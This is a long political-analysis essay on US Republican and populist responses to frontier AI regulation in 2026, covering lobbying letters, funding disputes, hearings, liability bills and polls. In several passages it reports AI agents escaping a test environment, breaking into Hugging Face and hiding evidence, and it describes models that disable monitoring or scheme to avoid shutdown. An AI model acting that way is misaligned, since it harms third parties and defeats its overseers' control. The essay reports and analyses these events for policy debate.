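On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before their release. More than 60 people signed it, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. Toscano and FLI's Jason Van Beek also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Around three dozen signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

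The letter compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it warned that the most powerful systems could, now or soon, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Another passage, which Gizmodo quoted, added elections and national defence to the list and described systems that companies had "deployed recklessly or without proper safeguards".

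These are mostly dangers of misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control.

The difference would affect what the government tested for. Suppose one model does whatever its user asks, including explaining how to make a virus more contagious. A second refuses all such requests, but in testing it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. An official working from the letter's list would block the first model and might approve the second, although the second is the one people could lose control of.

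Hacking is a partial exception, because a model that can break into a power station for a criminal can probably also escape a test environment on its own. Testing for that skill would help with both dangers. But requiring approval before release, like the ban on deployment in Hawley's bill, would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face two months later, which happened during testing.

The letter was stricter than Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act in one respect. His bill would let a company release a model after a bad test result, while the letter called for the government to have the power to block the release. Bannon stressed this point to Axios: "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Such a rule would apply to careful companies as well as reckless ones, and it would do little about the job losses he had been warning his audience about for more than a year. So his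 signature is fairly good evidence that he thought the technology itself was dangerous, though the danger described in the letter was mostly misuse.

Steinhauser and Van Beek work for groups that worry about loss of control, yet they signed a letter that leaves it off its list of dangers. They may have thought that Trump would respond better to warnings about terrorists and hackers than to warnings about loss of control. Other Republicans were willing to go further. On June 5 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana came much closer to raising loss of control when he asked the administration to consider the possibility that AI could improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

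### How the White House responded

The prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state AI laws. Some officials favoured testing models, but Axios reported that even they had backed away from the idea of government approval for models. The administration was already considering several ways to tighten its rules because more powerful models were about to come out.

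Fortune (2026) reported that within a week of the letter, technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off a planned executive order on AI. He signed a weaker one on June 2. It asked companies to voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

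Kremer called the order a win. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, called it an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)). Aguirre's description is more accurate, because the letter had asked for mandatory tests and a government veto and the order contained neither. The letter's influence is also unclear, because the White House was considering new rules before the letter arrived.

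The government then kept the details of the voluntary scheme secret, so people outside the government and the companies could not check whether the tests covered loss of control, misuse or both. In a September 9 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged Trump to release the details.

### The charge of hidden effective altruist money

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that a $1 billion campaign by effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributed much of the groups' money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Buterin, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted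 founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in each. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaire donors' main concern. If the donors paid for a campaign about extinction, it seems to have had little effect, since the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

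Critics found a better target in Humans First. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement to sell conservatives a programme of regulation and censorship. He called this programme "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", and Sacks used the same words about Humans First, according to Raw Story. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, claimed that the effective altruist movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That total includes political causes and general grantmaking, so it does not measure spending on AI.

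The critics are largely right about where Humans First came from. Staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) incorporated it, and CAIS lent it money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The publication Transformer reported all this, although Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years, that Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". These statements may all be literally true, but a group that owes money to its founder's employer is not completely independent of it, and outsiders cannot judge how dependent Humans First is without knowing the size of the loan.

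The claim that anybody hid these links is weaker. In March, a month before the group became a conservative organisation, an organiser told Spitfire News that CAIS had incubated it. ARI lists Coefficient Giving on its website. The Dossier reasonably complained that the Humans First site did not mention Zhang and his colleague, but leaving them out is far from keeping the links secret. The Dossier did not name any donors to Steinhauser's Alliance.

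FLI's case is less clear. It says that it is not affiliated with effective altruism (Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*), but it discloses that Tallinn, whom Weiss-Blatt counts among the movement's big donors, is one of its five directors and helps to decide its positions. An organisation can be unaffiliated with a movement and still share some of its donors, so the denial does little to show how close the two are.

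Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards and funds campaign groups in both parties, is a better example of concealed money. It had passed at least $5.5 million to those groups from donors it would not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Anthropic had given it another $20 million that it could not use to influence federal elections. One of the campaign groups it funds exists to support Republicans.

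The money also cannot explain what most of the populists believe. Hawley was investigating Google in 2017, and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book on transhumanism in 2023. Allen had talked about the subject on "War Room" for five years before he left to help start Humans First, and he was using the phrase "humans first" by May 2025, before his talks with CAIS. The Dossier conceded that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's views might be genuine, and said that the campaign's architects "didn't build these views" but "harvested them". If so, the donors paid to amplify existing opinions, as most political donors do.

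Kremer has a much shorter record. In June 2026 she said that a year earlier she would not have believed she would be doing this: "I would have told you to put down the crack pipe". She had noticed protests against data centres in 2024, and she told the Washington Examiner that stories of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. She may be sincere, but the critics have a stronger case against her than against Bannon, because a safety group recruited her to an organisation it had just set up.

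She does not seem to have been following a donor's instructions in her later choices. Humans First turned to protests against data centres, and it originally asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from Anthropic, the company that Sacks's side accuses the safety movement of helping.

The critics have interests too. Transformer identified Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI and does not disclose its donors. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Toscano made a similar accusation against Sacks, calling him "a representative of Big Tech" in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

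### What the safety groups gained

The clearest gain was the defeat of the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another group that works with both parties, told Woolf that he could not remember the technology industry suffering a defeat like it. Safety groups could supply legal analysis, but unlike Bannon, they could not have filled Republican senators' phone lines.

Steinhauser recommended Kremer because she could draw crowds and handle the media, and her history with Trump made it difficult to call her his enemy. She was meeting members of Congress in July 2026.

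She had much less success with the White House. Nobody in Humans First had any access or influence there, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The source was familiar with the administration, which wanted the group to look unimportant, so this may be exaggerated. But the June order was closer to what the industry wanted than to what the letter asked for.

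Conservatives attacked Humans First even though it had a conservative leader. According to Transformer, the April 2026 change made the criticism worse. Berrien wrote in *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, that Humans First "poses as conservative" and was using a leftist network to set up its protests.

### What the alliance cost

The safety groups' populist partners often had different goals. Allen told Transformer that he had never been convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he found the safety groups' warnings compelling enough to build a movement on, "even if exaggerated", in Transformer's paraphrase. He quit Humans First when it split into left-wing and right-wing organisations, and McCoy quit the other organisation. By August, neither organisation had announced an executive director.

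When Humans First turned to data centres, it moved further from the issue of humans losing control of AI. On its day of protest in July, more than 30 people gathered in Kenilworth, New Jersey, to oppose a data centre project by the company CoreWeave. Apart from one local organiser, none of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop the data centre, but if they succeeded, CoreWeave could build it elsewhere, and no AI model would be tested as a result. Blocking enough data centres could slow AI development, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike.

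Partners also bring unrelated disputes into an alliance. Some progressives in Kenilworth worried that marching with Humans First would associate them with white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. The group's Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a false certificate saying that Trump won Georgia in 2020. Such associations give people a reason to avoid those who say an AI system can deceive its developers, though they have no bearing on whether that claim is true.

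Spitfire News made a more substantial objection from the left. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's consent for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Enforcing it would probably mean checking everyone's age, and so collecting identity documents from adults. At the New York meeting, nearly everybody raised a hand to say they feared mass surveillance. Spitfire News also argued that Democrats might supply the votes for such laws and Republican officials would then decide how to apply them. A federal power to approve AI models would raise the same problem, because whoever was president would control it.

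Alliances also limit the deals that safety groups can make, because a group that gave up state child safety laws in exchange for federal tests of frontier models would lose the support of the pastors and parents allied with it.

The most serious danger is that concern about AI becomes confined to one faction. A 2025 Pew poll found similar concern in both parties, with 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Washington Post that money flowing into the opposing camps had already polarised the field. She said that policymakers now either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it.

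Separate organisations for each party might reduce this danger, since each could use its own side's language while asking for the same tests. That was roughly the plan when Humans First split. But the plan needs both organisations to be running, and in August the one on the left was still getting started.

It also depends on how the language affects the message. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter warning the administration that frontier models "can behave in ways their developers do not intend". Allen described the same kind of event to a hard-right audience in Dallas. He called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies", according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*. His version recognisably describes loss of control, and conservatives may well remember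 it better than the letter. It would also put off most people who disagree with him about immigration, and a law on frontier AI would need some of their votes.

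## The warnings of September 2026 and the Republican response

Before September 2026 the populists rarely had to choose between fearing AI and distrusting the companies that build it. Both were reasons to oppose the moratorium and support rules for frontier developers. Then the companies' leaders called for a slowdown themselves, partly because people might lose control of the technology. Anyone who feared that now had a reason to agree with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, two of the three men Steve Bannon had called horsemen of the apocalypse a year earlier.

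### The break-ins and the warnings

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to DWT (2026). An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. More disclosures followed, some about government websites. By October 2, such attacks were "seemingly routine", according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

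Before the September warnings, at least two House Republicans had joined Democrats on bills about the incidents. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu of California. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading AI company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Mike Lawler of New York backed the milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidance on securing agents (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Moran's bill directly addresses loss of control, but an order to shut down a model helps only if the company can still obey it.

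In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (Nicastro 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI aligned with human aims, agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That weekend Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for voluntary cooperation and regulation to slow the industry down. Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported the idea.

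The break-ins showed that agents could get out of a test environment and attack strangers' computers, which is a fairly mild loss of control. But Coxon and Hubinger were warning about human extinction, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. A senator could therefore believe everything the companies disclosed about the summer and still reject the forecast.

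### Trump's reply

President Trump rejected it on Monday, September 14. He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (Mitchell's *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (2026)). In another post that day, quoted by Solender, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", like his impeachments. A week later he promised to "only encourage" AI, including superintelligence (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance was milder, telling reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be a consensus between Congress and the administration.

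Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the Justice Department would rein them in if necessary. This is a reasonable answer to a company that breaks the law, but a poor one to a model that has escaped, because prosecutors usually act after the damage is done and the threat of prosecution would not deter a model.

He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He apparently meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it counts against the view that the companies were after money. If the rules would ruin them, sincere fear becomes a more likely explanation for their request.

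### Three senators who were not buying it

More than a dozen Republicans in Congress told the television network MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). This was an unusual break with Trump, but it committed them to little, because a lawmaker can take AI seriously over cyberattacks, lost jobs or China.

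Ted Cruz at first sounded alarmed as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on September 10, quoted him calling the risks "dangerous and frightening" and noted that he wanted guardrails. He was more suspicious in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), which appeared on September 23 and also quoted Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Ted Budd of North Carolina. Each of the three thought that self-interest explained the warnings, but they had different theories:

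- Cruz saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they wanted the government to protect them from competitors.
- Scott said that businesses used to ask him for regulation when he was governor, and that they always wanted less competition. He added that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family".
- Budd asked whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He saw no need to slow down while China did not, but he did want the companies' engineers to concentrate on safety.

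Cruz's two statements are compatible, because a company can exploit a real danger. He was also negotiating that month over a federal power to block unsafe models, so he had evidently not dismissed the danger.

Scott's remark about families goes further, since it implies that the builders do not believe their own warnings. But continuing to work on AI does not prove that a person is lying, because someone who thinks a rival will build the same thing anyway might carry on in the hope of doing it more safely. And Coxon did give up a lucrative job, as Scott would expect of a frightened employee.

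None of the three senators is a populist, and Cruz is usually an ally of the tech right. But any populist who has spent years saying that technology companies lie could reason the same way, and conclude that if Amodei and Altman cannot be trusted about censorship or jobs, there is no reason to believe them about extinction.

### What populist and conservative outlets made of it

Some conservative commentators reasoned this way. Mollie Hemingway, the editor-in-chief of The Federalist, said the companies wanted to censor people after Trump left office and "keep anybody else out for decades to come", according to LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*. Her complaint combines an accusation of regulatory capture with the old charge that technology companies silence conservatives, which Josh Hawley was making in 2019.

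Sundance (2026), the pseudonymous writer of the populist blog The Conservative Treehouse, went much further. *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized* suggested that somebody had already planted an AI virus in an important system and would set it off before the election. Barack Obama, Musk and Amodei would then say they had warned everyone, and blame Trump. Sundance offered no evidence. The theory also makes its believers very hard to persuade, because they would take a real AI break-in at a bank as proof of the plot.

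The Daily Wire took a less extreme position. It called the publicity around Anthropic "an op", but held that people should take the concerns seriously even if the motives behind them were bad. This treats whether the warnings are true as a separate question from whether the companies would profit from them. People who make the capture argument tend to conflate the two.

On the first question, the critics have a point. If every frontier company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, and rules that require expensive safety work favor companies that can afford it. But many of the proposals before Congress applied only to the largest developers. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, would start at $5 billion in revenue, so they would not apply to small competitors.

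On the second question, the break-ins matter more than anyone's motives. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI's staff had noticed it, so that part of the case for concern does not rest on OpenAI's word. The disclosure also reflected badly on OpenAI. The forecast of extinction has no such independent support, so discounting it for self-interest is more reasonable.

Writing in The American Conservative, a magazine of the populist right, Nicastro accepted the warnings. He began by writing that the end of civilisation had become "a little more thinkable". He agreed with Amodei about the danger but made fun of the title of his essay. He was harsher about the White House, which he accused of using effective altruism as a bogeyman to explain away every doubt about AI.

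### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

Bannon also kept his distance from the companies while calling for restrictions. On September 15 he and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who works with the Democrats, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, organised the event.

Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" rather than a progressive or conservative issue. He said Trump's ignorance of the subject was embarrassing and challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want guardrails. Bannon spoke next and also demanded tougher rules, saying Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

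Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, with no chip exports, no black-market chips and no stolen technology. In his speech, he put this before domestic regulation.

The disagreement matters to anyone worried about loss of control, because a superintelligence that escapes from a laboratory in Beijing is as dangerous as one that escapes in San Francisco. If a quarantine set Chinese developers back three years, the United States could use that time to slow down and work on safety without falling behind, which would weaken the main argument against regulation. But the quarantine would not make Chinese developers any more careful, and they might still build the dangerous system afterward. A treaty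 could prevent that if both governments kept to it. The two policies are difficult to combine, however, because under a treaty each government would need a way to check on the other, and China has less reason to allow inspections by a country that is trying to cut it off.

Bannon's plan also fits his general hostility to the Chinese government, so it is weak evidence of how much he fears AI. Sanders took a more direct approach to superintelligence, announcing that he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas the following week to ban its development.

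Bannon's appearance is still useful evidence for the third test. In September, a populist who cared only about opposing the companies had an easy excuse to turn against AI regulation, since Amodei and Altman were now asking for it. Hemingway used that excuse, but Bannon did not. He did not have to give anything up, though, because he could demand restrictions and denounce the oligarchs in the same speech without endorsing any plan the companies had written.

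### Hawley's two letters

Hawley first responded with a letter to congressional leaders. By September 15, he and Richard Blumenthal were asking for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, their bill on testing frontier models at the Department of Energy. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about agents' ability to damage the country's computer systems, according to Solender. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

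Hawley's reasons had changed. When he introduced the bill in 2025, he complained about Big Tech in his statement and did not mention loss of control. Now he was arguing from what the agents had done. The letter was a joint one with Blumenthal, who has always been more interested in the subject, but Hawley did not have to sign it.

The letter had little chance of prompting a quick vote. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

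In his other letter, to Altman, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. According to IAPP, he called the test that led to the attack "reckless", along with OpenAI's reported failure to take precautions once it knew what had happened. This letter was about OpenAI's conduct, and the word "reckless" suggests he thought a more careful company could have prevented the agents' escape.

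### The hearing on rogue agents

Hawley invited Altman to testify on September 30 at "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", a hearing of the Senate subcommittee he chairs. Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before, and that the company had met with members of Congress dozens of times in recent weeks.

One day earlier, Trump had met executives of the AI companies at the White House, where they signed a set of safety commitments that he called "morally binding". The commitments described controls and audits that companies should adopt, but they were voluntary. According to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarized reporting by Politico, Hawley's "populist push" had exposed a split with the president.

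LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley said at the hearing he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply worried about attacks by agents. This is about as clear a statement of his beliefs as he has given. Attacks by agents, a milder form of loss of control, had already happened.

The witnesses were more worried than he was:

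- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected future swarms to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they spend on control research.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that agents could become "competent schemers" that hide their aims to avoid being shut down. He wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development.
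- Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos described an AI model that guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility. That was misuse, since a person was directing the attack.
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, talked about gaps in the law.
- Chris Painter, the president of the AI testing organisation METR, also testified.

The other Republicans on the panel had different priorities. Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, though Ernst acknowledged people's fears of AI. Ashley Moody of Florida came closer to the subject of the hearing, asking about transparency and incident reporting, as well as fraud and harm to children. Kokotajlo responded to the concern about China by arguing that if American companies put less effort into making their models more capable, Chinese progress would slow too. That would be true to the extent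 that Chinese developers learn from American ones.

Hawley directed his harshest criticism at the companies. LaCasse reported his complaint that executives admit they have lost control of their product and then immediately deny responsibility for it. Hawley said they wanted to write the rules themselves and be exempt from antitrust law. He opposed the exemption, saying, "No, to them colluding any further."

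Hawley's outright refusal of the exemption suggests that he distrusted the companies more than he feared loss of control. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking it. Someone who mainly feared loss of control could support an exemption with close government supervision to make a slowdown possible, but someone who mainly distrusted the companies would expect them to use it to divide the market among themselves.

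His refusal would not prevent the government from ordering a slowdown, which a person who feared AI might well prefer. But Hawley has not proposed one, and his Risk Evaluation Act would not let the government stop a training run. In September he accepted the companies' account of what their agents had done and asked for government tests, but he rejected the remedy the companies proposed and did not offer another way to slow them down.

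### The liability bill

Hawley's main proposal at the hearing was to make the companies pay. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He has preferred lawsuits to agencies since 2023, when he asked Altman why Congress should not just let people sue. Blumenthal, not Hawley, used the hearing to promote the bill on testing.

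Current law makes it hard to punish a company for what its AI agents do. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ohm pointed out that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the incident would produce something close to a criminal confession. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the statute in its current form for these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought there was some room to argue, because the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance, but no company could do so after several incidents.

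Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to settle the question, as *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1. The bill would amend the hacking statute to cover operators and developers of AI agents, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The penalties would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison. State attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

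### Liability compared with testing

Suppose a company is testing an agent it knows is good at hacking, and a careless engineer leaves the test environment connected to the internet. The agent gets out and disables a hospital's computers. The company would probably be liable under the Hawley-Murphy bill, because it knew about the ability and did not take an obvious precaution. It would not matter that the agent was never on sale. This improves on Hawley's earlier bills, since the AI LEAD Act covers only products that a company has sold or distributed, and the ban in the Risk Evaluation Act applies only to deployment.

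If the company did everything a sensible expert would recommend and the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, the company would owe nothing under the bill as 葉 describes it, because its precautions were reasonable. The hospital would be just as badly off. Ohm suggested strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, which would make the company pay even if it had been careful. Hawley's bill is narrower than that, although his phrase about breaking and paying sounds like strict liability.

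Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill would also deter companies less as the possible damage grew. If a company with $20 billion in assets had a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss would be only $200 million. If it could earn $1 billion from the model, it would have a financial reason to take the risk. The threat of prison changes this calculation for executives, because the company's assets do not limit their sentences, but only if they expect prosecutors to prove that they were reckless, and if the disaster leaves prosecutors able to act.

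Finally, somebody has to trace the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide the evidence, and more capable agents may succeed.

Testing before release avoids several of these problems. It applies to careful companies, happens before the harm, and doesn't require anyone to identify a culprit. Its main weakness is that the tests might not work. Hobbhahn told the senators that models are getting better at noticing when people are testing them and at hiding their intentions. Passing the tests would therefore be weaker evidence that a model is safe. Liability does not depend on the tests, because the company would be legally responsible for what its agent did.

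Mandatory tests and a liability rule could support each other. If the Department of Energy had told a company in writing that its agent could break into hospitals, the company could hardly claim later that it did not know. Without mandatory tests, a liability rule might encourage some companies not to look closely at what their agents can do, although the words "should have known" are meant to discourage that.

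Hawley supports both bills, but his emphasis on liability is weaker evidence of his fear of AI than his letter with Blumenthal. By mid-October the Trump administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Trump calls AI takeover a hoax, so a person can support liability without fearing takeover, for example because they think of AI agents as ordinary products that companies sometimes make badly.

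### Hawley's call to stop building data centres

After the Republicans' heavy losses in the November elections, Hawley urged his Senate colleagues to pass several measures before they lost their majority. One was a national moratorium on data centre construction, which was separate from the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws that he had fought. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York, already had a bill in the House for a data centre moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The following Tuesday, leading House Democrats also called for one (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)).

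Newsweek linked Hawley's call to the election results and to his earlier work on electricity prices. People who live near data centres complain about their power bills, noise, pollution and secret deals with local officials, which are separate issues from whether an AI system obeys its operators.

A moratorium could still affect loss of control indirectly. Companies need data centres to train and run their models, so if they could not build more, progress might slow down and safety researchers would have more time. But companies could go on training frontier models in the data centres they already had, or build new ones in another country. Trump complained in September that Google was planning a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. A moratorium would also treat a company that spent half its budget on safety the same as one that spent nothing on it.

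It is also much stronger than Hawley's GRID Act of February, which would let companies build new data centres if they supplied their own power. If electricity bills were his only concern, the GRID Act would be enough. He may have wanted to respond to the other local complaints, or to offer voters something simpler after a bad election. He may also have wanted to slow AI down, but a limit on training runs would do that more directly.

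### Amodei's plan and the dispute over existing law

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

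Sacks's charge is plausible for the waiting period, which would leave the leading companies in the same order as before. It is less plausible for the power to block training, since the companies with the most advanced models would be the most likely to have their work stopped. In asking for that power, the head of an AI company sought stricter control of AI than Hawley, the industry's best-known Republican critic in the Senate, had proposed in his Risk Evaluation Act.

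By early December House Democrats were planning to investigate the companies and to press for new rules on agents. House Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Trump had similarly argued in September that the government already had enough power over the companies. That argument is harder to apply to break-ins by agents because, as Bailey described, the main hacking law requires proof of intent and no human intended the attacks. Hawley's bill with Murphy would fill that gap, so Hawley remained closer to the Democrats than to his own party on this question.

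## Republican voters and the 2026 midterm elections

By the summer of 2026 most Republican voters wanted more regulation of AI, which put them closer to Josh Hawley than to President Trump. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives detailed figures by party, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, most of them the same people. In the second survey 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and only 9 per cent said "too much".

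### What Republicans worry about

The centre also asked how AI would affect various parts of American life over the next ten years. It did not ask about loss of control or extinction, so the closest figures come from other pollsters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from September 24 to 28. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of September 18 to 21. In a separate survey, YouGov asked, without naming AI, whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

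| Answer | Pollster | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy and data security | Annenberg, June–July | 65% | 74% |
| AI will have a negative impact on children's safety online | Annenberg, June–July | 57% | 66% |
| AI will have a negative impact on employment and jobs | Annenberg, June–July | 50% | 66% |
| Worried about losing their own job or hours to AI | Annenberg, February–March | 21% | 35% |
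| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg, June–July | 54% | 69% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 54% | 76% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 29% | 53% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, separate survey | 37% | 46% |

Republicans were more pessimistic about privacy and children than about jobs, and on both they were fairly close to Democrats. That may help explain why Hawley's bill on children and chatbots got through committee when his others did not. Half of Republicans expected AI to harm employment, but only 21 per cent (about 30 per cent of those in work) were worried about their own jobs. When Steve Bannon and Hawley warn about mass unemployment, most of their listeners probably think it will happen to other people.

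The AP-NORC poll has the question closest to loss of control. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. This is weaker evidence of fear than it looks, because respondents didn't have to give anything up in exchange for control, and "human control" could also mean that a doctor rather than a computer makes the final decision about surgery. Some people fear both job loss and loss of control. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, but he also brought up the film *The Terminator*.

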